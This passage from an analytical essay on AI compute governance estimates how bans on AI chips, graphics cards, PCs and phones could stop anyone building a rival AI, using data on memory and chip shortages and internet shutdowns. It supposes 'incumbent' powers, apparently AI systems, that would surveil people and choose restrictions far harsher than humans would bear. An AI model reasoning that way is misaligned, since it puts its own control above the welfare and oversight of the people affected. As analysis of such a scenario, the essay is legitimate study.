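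A simple projection shows how much the speed of research affects when one gaming card, running for a year, could match a frontier run. It assumes that chips stop improving and that, as in the earlier example, the compute needed must first fall 250,000-fold.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until one gaming card is enough | Years until the sixteen-chip limit has to drop below one H100 | Years of progress in one 7.2-fold jump |
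|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1.5-fold | 31 | 7 | 5 |
| 1.2-fold | 68 | 15 | 11 |
| 1.1-fold | 130 | 29 | 21 |

If restrictions reduced progress to 1.1-fold a year, home computers would stay below the threshold for more than a century, and the case for light enforcement would be strong. But a single discovery as important as the transformer would immediately bring the threshold 21 years closer, and between six and seven such discoveries would be enough to reach it. The transformer's experiments each ran on a single machine, so restrictions would have to cover experiments that small to prevent a similar discovery. Nobody knows whether a research ban could slow progress to 1.1-fold a year.

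In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it cannot. They expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient methods, or that some group will get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". They want a ban that lasts long enough for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent people, who might then be able to build superintelligence safely.

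The two sides are therefore partly talking about different lengths of time. Ordinary inspection might work for a few decades if research slowed a great deal, and that might be long enough for a government that planned to lift the ban. Incumbents that never wanted a human-built rival would need the ban to last indefinitely. They would also have a reason to prevent the biotechnology that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, since more intelligent people would be better at finding the methods the ban was meant to suppress.

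## Economic evidence on restricting computers that everyone uses

The incumbents could stop people from owning powerful computers instead of monitoring how they use them. A ban on data-centre AI chips would barely affect people who neither build nor use AI. But as the computing power needed to build rival AI fell, the incumbents would have to extend the ban to the graphics cards in gaming PCs and workstations, and eventually to ordinary PCs and phones. No government has tried these wider bans. The nearest evidence comes from periods when chips, memory or internet access became scarce for other reasons.

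### How many devices each ban would cover

| Ban | Yearly sales | In use | Main uses apart from AI | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | Stock tripled in 2025 | Equal to about 20 million H100s | Weather forecasts, physics and engineering simulations | AI companies, their customers, some scientists |
| Graphics cards and laptop graphics chips | About 70 million | Perhaps 350 million | Games, film editing, design | Gamers, small studios, engineers |
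| All PCs and phones | About 1.6 billion | Perhaps 6 billion | Work, payments, messages, schooling | Nearly everyone |

The figures for graphics hardware combine desktop cards with graphics chips for laptops and small PCs. Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) gives 44.8 million desktop cards for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped about 6.1 million chips for laptops and small PCs in the second quarter of 2026 and its rivals shipped almost none. At that rate, shipments come to about 25 million a year. The phone and PC figures are from the market research firm IDC, as reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The numbers of devices in use are rough estimates that assume phones last four years and everything else five.

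If the average graphics card had a twentieth of an H100's computing power, 350 million of them would equal about 17 million H100s, nearly matching all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Slow home connections make it very hard to use the cards together, but an enforcer worried about single cards would still have to count every one.

The line between graphics cards and ordinary computers is also hard to draw. Manufacturers shipped 72.8 million PC graphics processors in the third quarter of 2026, and about three-quarters of them were built into a computer's main processor (ITHome, 2026). A ban on separate graphics cards would not cover these, and chip companies could respond by making them more powerful, much as Nvidia designed new chips to fit the US export rules.

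### Whether a ban on AI chips would spare everyone else

The supplement to If Anyone Builds It argues that tracking advanced AI chips would have "few spillover effects" because the chips are so specialised. As evidence, it cites Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips, which has grown enormously since the AI boom began. No other field that uses these chips has grown comparably, so the supplement infers that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase.

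NVIDIA (2026) earned 93 per cent of its revenue from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, or $89.0 billion of $96.2 billion. Its data-centre revenue was about $3.8 billion in the quarter to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Even if all of that earlier revenue came from non-AI uses, the same amount would be only about 4 per cent of data-centre revenue today. If non-AI revenue had tripled since then, it would still be only about 13 per cent. This suggests that most of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue now comes from AI.

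But 4 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 800,000, enough for five of today's frontier training runs. If an enforcer exempted scientists' and engineers' chips from inspection, that much hardware would go unchecked, so the incumbents would have to inspect weather centres and engineering firms as well as AI companies. Inspection would cost those users much less than losing their chips, and the supplement's claim is about tracking and monitoring.

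Nvidia's revenue split is also a poor guide to numbers of devices, because data-centre chips are so expensive. Most of the devices an enforcer would have to find if the threshold fell far enough are in homes and offices, even though data centres bring in most of the revenue. Nvidia shipped about 17.4 million graphics chips for desktops and laptops in the second quarter of 2026. All its business outside data centres earned $7.2 billion in roughly the same period, so those chips brought in at most $415 each on average, against about $30,000 for an H100.

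A year earlier, when Nvidia still reported gaming separately, Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* (2025) put gaming revenue at $4.3 billion of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025. Nvidia reported another $760 million from professional visualisation, which covers workstations for designers, film-makers and others. A ban on graphics cards would therefore have removed about 9 per cent of the company's revenue and deprived its customers of a great many computers.

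The supplement also considers the effect on factories. Some make both AI chips and phone chips, but the authors think inspectors could tell the two apart, so a factory could stop making AI chips and continue making phone chips. Halting AI chip production now would probably make consumer devices cheaper, because the two compete for memory. The long-run effect is less clear, because memory makers are building new plants largely to serve AI customers and might cancel some of those plants if they lost those customers.

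### How much firms depend on AI

"Non-AI use" is a narrow measure of spillover because it leaves out everyone who uses AI for ordinary work. A company that uses an AI model to answer customers would lose something from a shutdown, even if it has never tried to build one.

Nvidia's sales give some idea of how far this demand has spread. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) divides that into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Sales to the second group almost tripled in a year, while sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71 per cent.

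At that rate, the world spends about $430 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products, or 0.4 per cent of a $100 trillion economy. Buyers may lose much more or much less than this under restrictions. Some firms may depend heavily on a service that costs them very little, and others may have bought chips for products that nobody will want. Cloud companies also buy many of the chips to train future models, and a ban on new training would strand that investment without removing any existing service.

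Suppliers would lose money too. By October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion worth of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly because of long contracts for memory. If the incumbents suddenly banned AI chips, somebody would have to absorb the losses on those contracts. Phasing in the ban over several years would avoid most of these losses, but an enforcer might not have that long if the cost of building rival AI is falling.

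Barnett would let existing AI systems keep running partly for these reasons. He expects dependence on AI to become personal as well as commercial, since people may come to rely on AI companions and assistants. If the incumbents allowed inference and banned only new training, most firms would keep the AI they have now and lose only future improvements.

### What a shortage of memory did to phones

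AI data centres have made ordinary devices scarcer without any ban. Multiyear contracts and AI orders now take up roughly half of memory makers' available capacity. An IDC analyst quoted in IT-Online's *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come* (2026) says memory costs have risen by about 350 per cent in a year. Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) forecasts no recovery before 2028.

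IDC forecasts 953 million phones for 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025, and expects the average price to reach $682, up from about $455 in 2025. But IDC cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million between August and December, and a rival firm, Counterpoint, expects the number to fall by only 6 per cent next year, while IDC expects 12.6 per cent.

Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects sales of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop is larger than the whole market's, so sales of more expensive phones would rise slightly, partly because some phones that used to cost $190 now cost more than $200. IDC expects 2027 sales to fall 20.1 per cent in the Middle East and Africa but only 3 per cent in the United States.

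Revenue figures show almost none of this. IDC expects phone makers' revenue to grow 1.9 per cent in 2027, to $650 billion, while they sell 137 million fewer phones. An incumbent that judged a restriction's harm by company revenue would conclude that it had done little, even though many poorer people had gone without a phone.

The memory shortage is an imperfect guide to the effects of a ban. Analysts estimate the shortage's effect by comparing sales before and after memory became expensive, but other things changed too. Jon Peddie, whose research firm counts graphics cards, also blames the war in Iran for higher prices. The shortage is also milder than a ban would be, since anyone willing to pay can still buy a phone.

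It also understates the harm that a permanent restriction would do, because people can keep using their old devices. IDC says many buyers are doing this. If a phone lasts L years and sales stop completely, the share still working after t years is roughly

share left = 1 − t ÷ L

If phones last four years, a permanent ban on new ones would leave three-quarters of today's phones working after one year and none after four. By comparison, IDC's forecast amounts to losing about 14 per cent of normal sales in 2026 and 25 per cent in 2027. Together that is about four-tenths of one year's sales, or a tenth of all phones in use. People can make up some of that loss by repairing old phones.

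The same delay would be a problem for the enforcer. If cards last five years, incumbents who relied on a sales ban would have to impose it five years before a single card could match a frontier run. By the earlier projection at threefold progress, they would have to end sales within six years, or within three if cards keep improving, while the cards are still harmless. The alternative is to take working cards from their owners. At $400 each, buying back 350 million would cost about $140 billion, a little more than Nvidia now earns in a quarter, but many owners might refuse to sell.

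Gamers and people who build their own PCs also brought their purchases forward to late 2025 and the first half of 2026, before prices had finished rising. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million desktop graphics cards in the second quarter, the most since early 2022, and sales of the most powerful cards rose sharply even as their prices went up. Shipments then fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter. People who expected a ban would have a stronger reason to hoard than these buyers, who expected only higher prices. Their hoarding would spread the most powerful cards among private homes just before the incumbents had to find them.

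### The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023

The chip shortage that began in 2020 is better evidence of what happens when other industries cannot get enough chips. Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected to sell fewer cars. Demand recovered sooner than they expected, but by then chip factories were busy filling orders for computers and other electronics.

In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the chip shortage would reduce carmakers' production that year by 7.7 million vehicles and their revenue by $210 billion. Such estimates compare the number of vehicles companies planned to build with the number they could build after factory stoppages. The lost revenue comes to about $27,000 per vehicle, even though some of the missing chips cost only a few dollars, because a carmaker cannot finish a car without every necessary part.

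US officials often quoted an estimate that the chip shortage reduced American output in 2021 by $240 billion, or about 1 per cent. The estimate depends on how much the country would have produced with enough chips, which is difficult to work out because the pandemic was also disrupting shipping, work and consumer demand that year. The 1 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide at best.

The chip shortage did damage in 2021 even though chip companies sold a record number of chips that year. Supply was growing but fell short of demand, and some chips were the wrong kind or in the wrong place. An actual cut in the supply of general processors would probably do much more damage.

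In other ways, the car figures may exaggerate the cost of a ban. Some buyers bought a car later, so part of the lost production was only delayed. Carmakers also had almost no warning, whereas an enforcer could give companies years to redesign their products. Most importantly, many of the missing chips were simple controllers for things like brakes and windows. A sensible enforcer would exempt these chips because they are useless for training AI.

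That exemption would greatly reduce the burden of a ban on general processors. Cars, washing machines and power stations could keep their controllers while people gave up fast PCs and phones. The enforcer would still have to make sure factories didn't sell more powerful chips labelled as controllers, and lower the permitted speed as algorithms improved.

### What internet shutdowns cost

Governments sometimes turn off the internet during protests, elections or school exams. These shutdowns are the closest thing to a deliberate restriction on general computing, and researchers have tried to work out what they cost. In *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (2016), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution examined 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over twelve months. In simplified form, the method is:

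loss = output per day × days × share of the economy that depends on the internet × share of people cut off × multiplier

The multiplier accounts for sales that businesses lose because their customers or suppliers are offline. West called his total conservative because it left out lost tax revenue and the effect on investor confidence.

In *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), written for Facebook, the accountancy firm Deloitte similarly estimated that a complete internet shutdown in a highly connected country would cost $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. That is $2.36 per person a day, or about $860 over a year, which is 1.9 per cent of output in a country that produces $45,000 per person per year.

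Deloitte estimated the cost of a temporary shutdown, so 1.9 per cent of income is not a reliable estimate of what a rich country would lose by giving up the internet permanently. Multiplying by 365 assumes that the last day does no more damage than the first. During a short outage, shops have stock, staff remember their appointments, and everyone expects the service to come back. After a few months, firms that depend on online orders would close and banks would need a different way to make payments. Both figures are also ten years old, and people have since moved much more of their work online.

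A formula that counts all the sales a business misses during an outage as lost will overstate the damage if the business recovers some of them the next day. A long shutdown could also cost less per day than a short one in some respects, because over years people can reopen bank branches and train clerks. Rich economies functioned in 1980 with very few computers, but they had the buildings, paper records and staff to do so, and rebuilding all of that would be slow and expensive.

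The larger weakness of these studies is that they assume most of what they need to measure. A researcher who puts the digital share of the economy at 10 per cent will estimate twice the loss of one who puts it at 5 per cent, even if the shutdown's actual effect was the same. An observed fall in output would be better evidence, but governments tend to order shutdowns during unrest, which also reduces output.

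I would therefore treat the losses from the chip shortage (about 1 per cent of output) and in the shutdown studies (about 2 per cent) as lower bounds on the loss from a lasting ban on general computers. I can find no good way to derive an upper bound from them.

### Renting computers instead of owning them

The incumbents could greatly reduce the harm by letting people use computers remotely without owning them. Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage remote access through cloud companies. Customers could then use the chips from anywhere, while the chips would stay in a few large buildings that inspectors can visit.

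This would change little for users of AI chips, because most people who use AI already rent it or use a service that runs elsewhere. It could also work for much of what graphics cards do. In cloud gaming, the game runs in a data centre, and the player's device only sends commands and displays video. An engineer could design a bridge in the same way. Hosting might also take fewer chips, since most home computers are idle for most of the day. If no more than one in five graphics chips were busy at once, 70 million hosted chips could replace 350 million in homes and offices.

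Distance limits this sharing. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a site 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds to every response and a site 10,000 kilometres away adds at least 100. Many gamers could not tolerate the longer delay, though a film editor could. Most people would therefore need a site on their own continent, and people on the same continent tend to want to play in the same few hours of the evening.

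Hosting cannot work for machines that have to run without a connection. A car cannot wait for a distant computer before it brakes, and hospital equipment has to work during a network failure. Hosting would also exclude many of the people already losing access to cheap phones, because their connections are poor. All of these users would need their own processors, which the incumbents would have to exempt and then inspect.

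Hosting also makes everyone depend on a few sites. An outage that now affects one company could stop work across a region, and whoever ran the sites could cut off any person or town. They could also read people's private files, because a host has to learn something about a job to check whether it is training a rival AI.

A builder could also rent a hosted computer. Moving all gaming and office work into the same buildings would make a disguised training run harder to detect, because there would be more ordinary computing around it.

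People would still need a device to connect with. Suppose the incumbents allowed only terminals that perform 10 billion operations a second, about the speed of a very cheap hobby computer. Each could do about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in a year, roughly 6,000 times less than the gaming card in the earlier projection. Replacing every gaming card with a terminal would gain the incumbents eight years at threefold yearly progress, five at sixfold and nineteen at 1.57-fold. The terminals' small memory might add more time, but hosting would only postpone the problem of dangerous home computers.

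### Who bears the loss

A government that bans useful machines makes its own country poorer and collects less tax. An incumbent would feel a similar loss only to the extent that it receives some of what humans produce, through trade, taxes or ownership:

loss to the incumbent = share of human output it receives × total loss to humans

Suppose a ban on general computers cost humans 10 per cent of a $100 trillion economy, or $10 trillion a year. An incumbent that received 5 per cent of human output would lose $500 billion a year. Watching everyone, at 100 watts per person, would use about $720 billion of electricity a year by the earlier estimate. The ban would therefore be cheaper for the incumbent, even though humans would lose about fourteen times the cost of the surveillance. The incumbent would prefer surveillance only if it received more than 7.2 per cent of human output.

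The 10 per cent is invented for the example, and the surveillance figure leaves out chips and sensors. But the gap between the incumbent's loss and humans' loss does not depend on the exact numbers. Any incumbent that receives a small share of human output will tend to choose restrictions far too harsh from a human point of view.

An incumbent might trade mostly with rich regions, because they produce most of what it wants. It would then lose very little from a restriction that fell mainly on people who buy phones for under $200. It could keep the factories it needs well supplied with computers and let everyone else go without them.

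Incumbents that relied on human factories would have to be more careful than the formula implies. They would need particular goods, such as chip-making machines and transformers, and the car industry's experience suggests that one missing part can do a lot of damage. A factory that makes power equipment has thousands of suppliers, many of them small firms with ordinary PCs. The incumbents could exempt those firms, but they would have to know which ones mattered, and each exemption would leave computers and skilled people together.

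The formula gives a loss of nearly zero for an incumbent with its own mines, power stations and chip factories. The economic cost would not restrain such an incumbent, but it might still hold back for fear that a desperate population would fight.

Timing makes this worse. While building an AI still takes a large cluster, incumbents can get by with restrictions on data-centre chips, and they probably still need human industry. By the time home computers become dangerous, incumbents may have replaced that industry with their own. If so, they would no longer share the economic cost of the harshest restrictions when those restrictions became useful to them.
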